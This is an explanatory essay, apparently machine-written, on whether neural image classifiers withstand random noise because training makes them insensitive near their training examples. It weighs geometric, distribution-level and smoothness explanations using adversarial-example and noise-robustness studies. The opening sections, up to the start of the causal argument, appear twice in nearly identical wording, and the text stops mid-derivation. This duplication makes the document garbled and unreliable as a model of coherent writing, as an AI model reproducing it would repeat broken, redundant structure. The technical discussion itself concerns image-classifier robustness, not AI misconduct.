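# Do neural classifiers resist noise because they reject it near their training examples?

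## What the account claims and what it competes with

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings come from training on many labelled examples. Researchers studying how classifiers behave under noise mostly use three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 grey pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes).

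Trained classifiers tolerate a good deal of random noise. A network will usually still label a photograph of a dog correctly after moderate speckle is added. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that the same kind of network fails under much smaller changes if they are carefully chosen. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would alter the label. For every network and image they tried, it found one that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The weakness persists. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, evaluate a standard CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker may shift each pixel value by about 3% of its range.

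The near-example account is one explanation of why random noise has so little effect on neural classifiers. According to this account, training makes a network insensitive to noise near its training examples but leaves it sensitive at inputs unrelated to the data. This is a natural guess, but it combines several claims, and evidence for one of them gives little support to the others.

### The observation in numbers

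An image with d pixel values is a point in a d-dimensional input space. For MNIST, d is 784, and for CIFAR-10, which has three colour values per pixel, it is 3,072. Isotropic noise has the same expected strength in every direction. It is usually generated by adding an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, which moves the point a distance close to σ√d. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of σ = 0.1 moves an MNIST image by about 2.8 units and a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5.

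The last layer of the network produces one raw score, or logit, per class (f₁, f₂ and so on), and the label is the class with the highest logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by dividing exp(f_i) for each class i by the sum of exp(f_j) over all classes. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their logits are equal, as defined in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026). An image's margin is its distance to the nearest boundary at which the label changes. An attacker makes an adversarial example by moving the image across that boundary by the shortest route they can find.

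One of the MNIST networks tested by Szegedy and colleagues had two hidden layers of 100 units and made no errors on its training images. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors, and noise of σ = 0.3, about five times as strong, caused errors on 5% of the images. In the same paper, 51% of digits were still classified correctly under noise of σ = 1, which made them hardly readable to a person. The error rates at 0.1 and 0.3 come from noisy copies of training images, so on their own they don't show whether the network would resist noise as well on images it had never seen.

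### Measuring sensitivity

Measuring how far the output moves under noise is a finer way to study its effect than counting flipped labels. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) uses the Jacobian norm. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For very small Gaussian noise with variance ε per pixel, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖², because the noise in different pixels is independent and the cross terms average to zero. The norm therefore measures the effect of an average direction rather than the worst one, which an adversary would look for.

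The approximation holds only over a limited range. Many networks use piecewise linear units, and such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a single affine function (a linear map plus a constant) on each. The derivatives of the logits at an image describe only the region that contains the image, and a step of 5.5 units may cross many others.

Where one measures also matters, because realistic images occupy a tiny part of the input space, called the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions, in an input space of 3,072. A random input, such as an image whose pixels are independent random numbers, will practically never fall near the manifold.

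### Two meanings of "reject"

"The network rejects noise" can mean that it damps noise, so that very little of a disturbance comes out. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, observed this in VGG-19, an image network, after training on CIFAR-10. When they injected Gaussian noise at one layer, with a length equal to 10% of the signal there, its relative effect shrank rapidly over the layers above. They define noise sensitivity as the expected squared change in the output divided by the squared size of the output, for noise scaled to the length of the input. By this measure, a layer can be sensitive to noise for one input and not for another, because the ratio is small when the input lines up with the directions the layer amplifies most. Isotropic noise spreads over all directions, so the layer amplifies it only by an average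 amount.

The phrase can also mean that the network does not give a confident label to an image that shows nothing. Classifiers do this poorly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to an MNIST network and counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. Nearly half of the errors were images labelled as fives. A comparable CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 93.4% on its noise images and labelled them as frogs especially often.

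The near-example account concerns how a network damps noise added to a recognisable digit, so a network's failure to reject an image of pure noise is not evidence against it. Labelling pure noise as a five doesn't show whether the network would change that label if more noise were added, and only that change bears on sensitivity. The two abilities also seem to be separable in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network that made no errors on Gaussian noise images, but its error rate on ordinary test digits did not significantly improve.

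### Three claims in one

The account breaks down as follows:

1. Sensitivity to noise is low around the training examples.
2. Sensitivity is higher at random inputs.
3. This difference is the reason the classifier keeps its labels under noise.

No published work seems to make all three claims together, so the credit belongs to several people. Novak and colleagues come closest on the two claims about sensitivity. They conclude that trained networks are more robust near the training data than away from it. Part of their evidence is an MNIST experiment in which the Jacobian norm dropped near training digits and stayed level along random paths. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier said, more loosely, that models built from linear parts "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold encompassing the training data". This was more about correct answers than sensitivity, though the picture is similar.

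Szegedy and colleagues described low sensitivity near training inputs as a common assumption in the field. Under this assumption, every input within a small enough radius of a training image should get the right class with high probability. Their adversarial examples show that this doesn't hold for all small changes, but they don't rule it out for random ones. Szegedy and colleagues described the regions where it fails as pockets that random sampling around an example rarely hits. Arora and colleagues measured damping on training data and left for future work whether the same properties hold over the whole domain, as the claim about random inputs requires.

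A separate theoretical literature studies random inputs. *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (2023) covers networks whose input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and whose output is also +1 or −1. A network is noise sensitive if, for large n, flipping a tiny random share of the entries in a random string makes its new output virtually uncorrelated with its original output. This is about as sensitive as a classifier can be. A network could in principle behave this way on random strings and still resist noise on the inputs that people care about.

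The causal claim has the least evidence. Novak and colleagues link low sensitivity to accuracy on new images (generalization), which is a different outcome from keeping the same label under noise.

### Why the cause does not follow from the contrast

If a trained network has low sensitivity at its training examples and high sensitivity at random inputs, I would not conclude that the low sensitivity explains its robustness, for a reason that a small calculation shows.

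## What the account claims and what it competes with

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings come from training on many labelled examples. Researchers studying how classifiers behave under noise mostly use three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 grey pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes).

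A trained classifier will usually still label a photograph of a dog correctly after a moderate amount of random noise is added. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that the same kind of network fails under much smaller changes if someone chooses them carefully. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would alter the label, and for every network and image they tried, it found one that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Standard networks still have this weakness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, evaluate a standard CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker can shift each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

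The near-example account is one possible explanation for why random noise has so little effect on neural classifiers. It holds that training makes a network insensitive to noise close to its training examples but leaves it sensitive at inputs unrelated to the data. The account combines several claims, and evidence for one of them does little to support the others.

### The observation in numbers

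An image with d pixel values is a point in a d-dimensional space, the input space. For MNIST d is 784, and for CIFAR-10, with three colour values per pixel, it is 3,072. Adding noise moves the point. Isotropic noise has the same expected strength in every direction, and is usually made by adding an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. This moves the point a distance close to σ√d. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of σ = 0.1 moves an MNIST image by about 2.8 units and a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5.

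The last layer of the network produces one raw score, or logit, per class (f₁, f₂ and so on), and the label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by dividing exp(f_i), for each class i, by the sum of exp(f_j) over all classes. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their logits are equal. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. An image's margin is its distance to the nearest boundary at which the label changes. An adversarial example is an image moved across that boundary by the shortest route the attacker can find.

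One MNIST network trained by Szegedy and colleagues had two hidden layers of 100 units and made no errors on its training images. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors, and noise of σ = 0.3, about five times as strong, caused a 5% error rate. These error rates come from noisy copies of training images, so on their own they don't show whether the network resists noise as well on new images.

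### Measuring sensitivity

Measuring how far the output moves is a finer way to study noise than counting flipped labels. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) do this with the Jacobian norm in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For very small Gaussian noise with variance ε per pixel, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖², because the noise in different pixels is independent and the cross terms average to zero. The norm therefore measures the effect of noise in an average direction, not in the worst direction, which an adversary would look for.

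The approximation has a limited range. A network with piecewise-linear units, as many have, divides the input space into linear regions and computes its logits in each with a single affine function (a linear map plus a constant). The derivatives at an image describe only the region containing that image, and a step of 5.5 units may cross many others.

It also matters where one measures. Realistic images lie on the data manifold, a tiny part of the input space. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions in an input space of 3,072. A random input, such as an image with independent random pixels, will almost never fall near the manifold.

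### Two meanings of "reject"

"The network rejects noise" can mean that it damps noise, so that very little of a disturbance reaches the output. Arora, Ge and colleagues observed this in VGG-19, an image network, after training on CIFAR-10 (*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, 2018). They injected Gaussian noise at one layer, with a length equal to 10% of the signal there, and its relative effect shrank rapidly over the layers above. They define noise sensitivity as the expected squared change in the output divided by the squared size of the output, for noise scaled to the length of the input. By this measure, a layer can be sensitive at one input and insensitive at another. The ratio is small when the input lines up with the directions the layer amplifies most, because isotropic noise spreads over all directions and the layer amplifies it only by an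 average amount.

The phrase can also mean that the network refuses to give a confident label to an image that shows nothing. Classifiers are bad at this. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to an MNIST network and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the mistakes. A CIFAR-10 network made the same kind of error on 93.4% of its noise images and labeled about half of those as frogs.

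The near-example account claims that a network damps noise added to a digit that is still recognisable, so a failure to refuse an image of pure noise is no evidence against it. Sensitivity is how much the label and its probability change when noise is added, and a network that labels static a five may or may not keep that label when more static is added. Refusal also seems to be a separate skill in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network that made no errors on Gaussian noise images, but its error rate on ordinary test digits did not significantly improve.

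### Three claims in one

The account breaks down as follows:

1. Sensitivity to noise is low around the training examples.
2. Sensitivity is higher at random inputs.
3. This difference is the reason the classifier keeps its labels under noise.

No published work seems to make all three claims together, so the credit belongs to several people. Novak and colleagues come closest on the two claims about sensitivity. They conclude that trained networks are more robust near the training data than away from it, based partly on an MNIST experiment in which the Jacobian norm dropped near training digits and stayed level along random paths. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier made a similar but looser remark, that models built from linear parts "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold encompassing the training data", though they meant correct answers more than sensitivity.

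Szegedy and colleagues treated low sensitivity near training inputs as a standard assumption in the field, meaning that every input within a small enough radius of a training image should get the right class with high probability. Their adversarial examples show that this doesn't hold for all small changes, but they don't refute it for random ones. The paper describes the misclassified regions as pockets that random sampling around an example rarely hits. Arora and colleagues measured noise damping on training data and left for future work whether the same properties hold over the whole domain, so their result doesn't establish whether networks also damp noise on random inputs.

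*Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (2023) presents a separate theory, which concerns random inputs. The networks take a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and output +1 or −1. A network is noise sensitive if, for large n, flipping a tiny random share of the entries in a random string makes its new output virtually uncorrelated with its original output. A network could in principle behave this way on random strings and still be very stable on the inputs that people care about.

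The causal claim is the least supported. Novak and colleagues link low sensitivity to generalization, meaning accuracy on new images, which is different from keeping the same label when noise is added.

### Why the cause does not follow from the contrast

A small calculation shows why finding low sensitivity at a trained network's training examples and high sensitivity at random inputs is not enough to conclude that the low sensitivity explains the network's robustness.

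Let F be the gap between the logit of the current label and the highest logit among the other labels. Small isotropic noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate changes F by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖∇F‖, where ∇F is the slope of the gap. The label flips when F falls below zero, so resistance to noise depends on the size of the gap relative to its slope, and a steep function with a large gap can be as resistant as a flatter one with a small gap.

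A two-class network might have a logit gap of 2 at some training example and 0.1 at some random input. Multiplying all its logits by five would reduce the sensitivity of its probabilities at the training example by a factor of about 460, because softmax is nearly flat once one class dominates. At the random input, sensitivity would rise almost fivefold. Both claims about sensitivity would then look much stronger, but the network's robustness would not change, because every input would keep its label, with or without noise. Ordinary training pushes in this direction, since the usual loss keeps falling as the logit gaps of correctly labelled examples grow. Measuring the sensitivity of the logits instead avoids the flattening, but the same scaling makes their slope five times as steep everywhere, again without changing any label.

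A classifier can also resist noise without being less sensitive near its training examples. The simplest classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested on MNIST was linear, so its logits have exactly the same derivatives at a training digit as at random static. Adversarial changes of 0.062 per pixel made it fail on every image, but Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 left it with an error rate of 5.0%, no worse than its 6.7% on clean training images. A drop in logit sensitivity near the examples cannot explain this resistance to random noise. Deep networks may tolerate noise for a different reason, but the linear case means that we need separate evidence that such a drop causes their tolerance.

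### The rival explanations

Much of the disagreement comes down to what happens in three places: at training images, at realistic images the network never saw, and at random inputs. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) uses this three-way design, with approximate counts of the linear regions in small neighbourhoods around 1,024 training, test or random points. The rivals differ from the near-example account in these ways:

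- The distribution-level version keeps the idea of learned insensitivity but spreads it around everything that resembles the data. If it is right, members (images from the training set) and comparable non-members should tolerate noise equally well. On the near-example account members should do better.
- Global smoothness is the view that the network damps noise about equally everywhere. If it is right, sensitivity at random inputs should be about as low as at the training examples.
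- The geometric explanation is that random noise rarely crosses a decision boundary in high dimensions, whatever the network has learned about noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that when the boundary is flat enough, a step in a random direction must be roughly √d times the margin to reach it. If this is the whole story, the margin and the number of dimensions should predict an image's noise tolerance, and its status as a member should add nothing.

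The near-example account differs from the distribution-level version because a network can treat images near its training examples differently from new images and still label both correctly. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a LessWrong post, describes a 2019 experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter on artificial data. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and each sphere was one class. Near the training points, the learned boundary bulged outwards so far that it took in the neighbouring patch of the other sphere. Near new points, it mostly ran between the spheres. Whether something similar happens with photographs has to be tested.

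The geometric explanation is harder to separate from the near-example account because it takes the margin as given, and training could produce a large margin by flattening the function around its examples. Both could then be partly right, with geometry supplying the factor of √d and training the margin it multiplies. Margins are small in practice, and in more than one direction. Paiton and colleagues searched around CIFAR-10 test images for perpendicular directions with a nearby boundary, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly over the first 50. But 50 directions are a small share of 3,072, so a random step lies mostly outside them. The near-example account adds to the geometric one only if networks without the learned insensitivity would change their labels under noise that real networks withstand.

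## How much noise resistance geometry gives for free

A flat decision boundary gives a classifier considerable resistance to random noise, whether or not its training involved noise. The near-example account has to explain resistance beyond that baseline, which has an exact formula for a linear classifier.

### The flip probability of a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier with two classes and an image at distance r from the boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel moves the image in all d directions at once, but only movement perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. The noise is isotropic, so its perpendicular part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The label flips when this number carries the image more than r towards the boundary:

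P(flip) = Φ(−r/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t.

The dimension d affects the flip probability only through the length of the noise. Noise of length L has a σ of about L/√d, so the flip probability becomes Φ(−(r/L)√d). Suppose the margin r is 0.5 and the noise length L is 5, ten times the margin. With the 784 dimensions of MNIST, r/σ is 2.8 and the label flips about 0.26% of the time. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, r/σ is 5.54 and the label flips about 1.5 times in 100 million. The calculation is the same whether the image is a training example, a new photograph or static.

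For a fixed margin, the ratio between the length of noise that a classifier tolerates and the length of the smallest change that flips its prediction grows with dimension, but the noise it tolerates per pixel does not. The example holds the length of the noise fixed, so the noise per pixel is only half as strong for CIFAR-10 as for MNIST. If σ is instead 0.1 for both datasets, a margin of 0.5 gives the same flip probability, about 3 in 10 million.

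With ten classes, there are up to nine boundaries. Adding the nine flip probabilities gives an upper limit on the total chance of a flip, but it overcounts noise vectors that cross several boundaries at once. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives an exact formula that corrects for this with a multivariate Gaussian distribution whose correlations come from the angles between the boundaries. For the CIFAR-10 example, even the upper limit is only about 1 in 7 million if all nine boundaries are at least 0.5 away.

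The protection that geometry gives depends on the noise being spread over many directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) analyzes Gaussian noise with any covariance. The ratio of tolerated noise to margin is about √d for isotropic noise but falls to about 1 if all the noise is perpendicular to the decision boundary.

### Curved boundaries

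Neural networks have curved boundaries, so a margin alone doesn't guarantee resistance to noise larger than the margin. If the region with the image's label were a ball of radius 0.5 around the image, the margin would still be 0.5, but every noisy copy at distance 5 would fall outside the ball and change its label. Similarly, in the near-example account, a small region of insensitivity around each training example would not protect it against noise that moves it ten times the region's radius. The protected region has to extend much further than the margin in almost every random direction.

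A step of length t parallel to a surface with radius of curvature R changes the distance to the surface by about t²/2R. Noise of length r√d runs almost parallel to the boundary, so the boundary's curvature changes the distance by about r²d/2R. This is small compared with the margin r only if R is much larger than rd/2, which is about 1,500 margins for CIFAR-10.

Fawzi and colleagues prove a rigorous version. They define the curvature κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where the fit is tightest. For two classes, their √d result carries over to a curved boundary, up to constants, if

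κr ≤ 0.2/(ζd)

where ζ depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. The condition is very strict. For a guarantee that holds with 80% probability along a single random direction, ζ is about 1,090, and R has to be about 17 million times the margin for a CIFAR-10 image. This is a sufficient condition and covers the worst case, so a network can violate it and still behave as if its boundary were flat.

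The evidence that real networks behave this way is mostly indirect. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead of measuring κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The slices looked nearly straight except where the boundaries of two classes met. They also picked random m-dimensional subspaces and searched each one for the smallest change that flipped the label. If the boundary is flat, the predicted length of that change is r√(d/m). With m at 1% of d, the measured length averaged 1.05 times the prediction for an MNIST network, 1.10 times for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.04 times for VGG-19 on ImageNet. Each search still covered a range of directions within its subspace (about 31 dimensions for CIFAR-10), so these results do not test purely random noise.

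Franceschi and colleagues did test random noise, measuring for each image the noise strength at which 1.5% of random draws changed the label. Their formula for this strength assumes only that, near the closest boundary point, the boundary lies between two parallel planes. They fitted one constant on a linear MNIST classifier and reused it unchanged for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. The formula accurately predicted the tolerated noise for several kinds of noise, from sparse to dense. I find this result more persuasive because a formula calibrated on a linear model worked for a deep network on photographs.

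### Large noise and small attacks together

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a simple model in which a classifier is accurate and tolerates large random noise but fails under small, deliberately chosen changes. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 2ε apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. For small ε the balls overlap heavily. But almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given plane through its centre, so almost every point is on the correct side of the boundary, about ε from it. An attacker needs a step only slightly longer than ε, while the chance that random noise of a fixed length causes an error falls exponentially with the dimension.

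This result requires the margin. If the classes are instead two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, the classifier is still perfect, but the typical distance to the boundary shrinks as 1/√d, which cancels the √d advantage. Noise of a fixed length therefore still flips a share of the labels however large d becomes.

Sutton and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks. For three datasets, they trained a separate network on each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used two ready-made networks with 1,000 classes. They attacked each correctly classified image along the gradient of the loss and recorded the smallest step that changed the label. Then they drew 2,000 random perturbations with lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that step, and counted the image as flipped if any of them changed its label. The table gives the results on images outside the training set, as medians over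 class pairs except for ImageNet. The last three columns are shares of the successfully attacked images.

| Dataset | Attack succeeded | Flipped at 2× | Flipped at 5× | Flipped at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
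| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The pattern fits the geometric explanation, and the much higher dimension of ImageNet images (150,528) would explain why they flip so rarely. The CIFAR-10 flip rate is harder to explain. If the boundary were flat and the attack step equal to the margin, 2,000 draws per image at ten times the margin would flip about 3 images in 100,000, but the experiment flipped 41%.

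One likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction, so its step is an upper bound on the margin. Suppose the true margin were 62% of the step. The noise would then be 16 times as long as the margin, about one draw in 3,800 would flip the label, and about 41% of images would flip at least once in 2,000 draws. To explain the 2.57% at five times the step, a minority of images would still need margins below a third of the step, or boundaries that curve towards them. These data therefore broadly support the geometric explanation, but they don't establish that the boundaries are flat.

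They also fit poorly with the near-example account. At ten times the attack step, noise flipped 41.19% of CIFAR-10 training images, almost the same as for test images. Scaling the noise to each image's own attack step could hide a difference in margins, but the attack steps were similar too. They averaged 1.25 for both training and test images in the aeroplane-automobile network, and 0.40 and 0.35 respectively in the cat-dog network. These averages leave out misclassified images, which are more common in the test set, so the comparison somewhat favours the test images.

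### From error rates back to distances

Older work uses the same formula in reverse, to calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. If the boundary is flat and noise of strength σ causes errors at rate μ, that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is more than 20 times farther away. On this view, small adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect given networks' error rates in noise.

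They checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that gave a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. They plotted medians over groups of 50 images, and most of these lay close to the line for a linear classifier. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples departed most from the line, with errors further away than expected from its noise tolerance.

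The flat-boundary formula fits individual images less well. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, it predicted an error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at the same wrong class (miniature poodle) found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024, where the classifier labelled the image an indri. If that boundary were flat, noise at the level used there (σ = 0.08) would push 38% of noisy copies across it. So either the classifier labels about 38% of noisy copies as indris, or the boundary is far from flat. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attack found an error at 0.159. The paper gives the prediction as 0.081, although its formula yields about 0.115 for the error rate it reports.

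Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to error regions of any shape. If noise around an image causes errors at rate μ (below one half), then the median distance from a *noisy copy* to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so it keeps errors as far from the noisy copies as possible for a given error rate. The geometric explanation requires that a large margin make errors in noise rare, but this upper bound on distance doesn't imply that.

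Synthetic data give a cleaner case. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet a search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 such points was 1.25 apart. Training used 50 million different points, so the network had little opportunity to learn anything special about each one. It still resisted random sampling while remaining vulnerable to search, even around new points.

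### Having a margin and damping noise

A network damps noise if its logits move little when noise is added, and it has a margin if the nearest decision boundary is far away. To a first approximation, the margin is the logit gap divided by the gap's slope. Damping can produce a margin by lowering the slope, but a larger gap can also produce one without extra damping. Counting flipped labels does not distinguish these two cases.

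Han and colleagues use this ratio to estimate the flip probability of neural networks without sampling. On a CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was accurate for weak noise but got worse as the noise grew. They got better estimates by averaging the gap over noisy copies of the image and then taking the slope of the average.

Ford and colleagues describe an adversarially trained MNIST network that withstands small adversarial changes to every pixel much better than an ordinary network does, but resists noise less well. Under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the network having learned to threshold pixel values. A threshold removes small changes completely but lets larger ones through, so the boundary is not flat on the scale of the noise.

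We can look for damping that the margin does not capture by checking whether a network's output flips less often than Φ(−r/σ) predicts from its measured margin. If it does, something beyond flat geometry is helping the network resist noise. The ordinary networks that Ford and colleagues tested mostly lay near the flat-boundary line, so a large extra effect of this kind is unlikely in them. But a network that got its margins by damping noise would lie on the same line.

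### What the baseline leaves unexplained

Geometry explains well why random noise is so much weaker than an attack of the same length. It does not explain the size of the margins, which strongly affects how often noise changes a label. In the CIFAR-10 example, with noise of length 5, reducing the margin from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the flip probability from 1.5 in 100 million to about 0.3%, and reducing it to 0.1 raises the probability to 13%.

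Margins vary with the images and the task. Sutton and colleagues found that the average attack step on training images was 0.40 for cats against dogs but 1.50 for automobiles against horses. Han and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 test images most resistant to noise tended to be brightly coloured, with an object that stood out from its background, while the least resistant had neutral colours and little contrast. These differences can arise even if the network never saw the particular image in training.

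The formula also doesn't distinguish data points from random inputs at equal margin. The two can still differ in noise resistance just because their margins differ, even in a linear classifier, whose logits are equally sensitive everywhere. Suppose the boundary passes through the point where every pixel is 0.5, and the random inputs have independent pixels, uniform between 0 and 1. Noise of length 5 in 3,072 dimensions then flips the label of about 10% of random inputs, because many of them lie close to the boundary. It flips a photograph with a margin of 0.5 about 1.5 times in 100 million. An experimenter who saw only the flip rates might wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned to reject noise near the data.

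Static could also look more resistant to noise than the data points, because a network that labels nearly all static as frogs may have large margins there. A fair comparison has to match data points and random inputs by margin. If the data points still change label less often under noise, flat geometry cannot be the reason. If the difference disappears, the near-example account can only explain the margins themselves, and training would have to produce larger margins around its own examples than elsewhere.

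## Theories of how training could produce insensitivity near examples

Training can widen a network's margins around its own examples by making the logits change less with the input there or by increasing the gap between them. Theorists have proposed mechanisms of both kinds and have also proved that some forms of sensitivity remain after training. Most of the proofs concern small networks with two classes and a single output f(x), whose sign gives the label and whose magnitude corresponds to the logit gap.

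### Layers aligned with the data

A network layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights, M. Arora and colleagues derive the noise sensitivity of this step exactly. They add noise η‖x‖, where the entries of η are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. The output then changes by Mη‖x‖, which has an expected squared length of ‖M‖_F²‖x‖². Here ‖M‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Dividing by the squared length of the original output gives

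noise sensitivity = ‖M‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²

For inputs of a given length, only the denominator depends on the direction of x. A matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values, and ‖M‖_F² is the sum of their squares. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has ‖M‖_F² = 199. A signal along the direction with singular value 10 has its squared length multiplied by 100, so its noise sensitivity is 199/100 = 1.99. A typical random vector has only about a hundredth of its squared length along that direction, so the matrix multiplies its total squared length by about 1.99, and its noise sensitivity is about 199/1.99 = 100.

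The noise in this definition is very strong, since each of its entries is typically as large as the whole signal. With noise that is 10% as long as the signal, the relative error after the layer is about 1.4% for the signal along the top direction and still about 10% for the random vector. A second layer aligned in the same way would reduce the 1.4% only to about 1.0%. The remaining error is noise along the top direction, which the layers amplify as much as the signal.

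The noise changes the output by the same absolute amount in both cases. The formula does not include distance from a training example, so any input along the top direction is protected, including a new photograph, while an input unrelated to the data usually is not. Alignment could therefore produce the contrast between data and random inputs without any special effect for training examples, as the distribution-level version predicts.

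Arora and colleagues tested for alignment in real networks by computing each layer's "cushion", ‖Mx‖/(‖M‖_F‖x‖), on training images. A layer's noise sensitivity is one divided by the square of its cushion. In VGG-19, training on CIFAR-10 greatly increased the cushions compared with random initial weights, especially from the eighth layer upwards. This is good evidence that training produces the alignment. But both sets of measurements used training images, so they don't show how the trained network treats random inputs.

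A second comparison used two copies of AlexNet, an older image network. One learned the true CIFAR-10 labels and the other learned randomly shuffled labels. Both fitted all their training images, but the first classified 77.22% of validation images correctly and the second only 9.86%. The first network had the larger cushions. Shuffled labels force a network to learn each image separately, so if insensitivity came from fitting individual examples, the second network should have had at least as much of it. This result favours the distribution-level version, although the comparison covers only one pair of networks and measures the effect of noise at each layer, not on the final label.

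Wei and Ma, in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, build a bound on test error from a related observation. The Jacobian norms between layers are much smaller on training data than the product of the layers' norms, which is an upper limit on sensitivity at any input. This does not show that networks are less sensitive near training data than elsewhere, because a network may not come close to that limit at any input. Wei and Ma also expect typical sensitivity to be far below the worst case on examples from the test distribution, not just on the training set.

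### From flatness in the weights to flatness in the input

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small random batches of examples. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, argue that SGD limits sensitivity at the training examples in particular.

Their argument starts in the first layer, where the network computes h = W₁x from its weights W₁ and the input x. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to h. The chain rule gives

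∇_W₁ f = g xᵀ and ∇ₓ f = W₁ᵀ g

The first gradient has norm ‖g‖‖x‖. The second has norm at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest singular value of W₁. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

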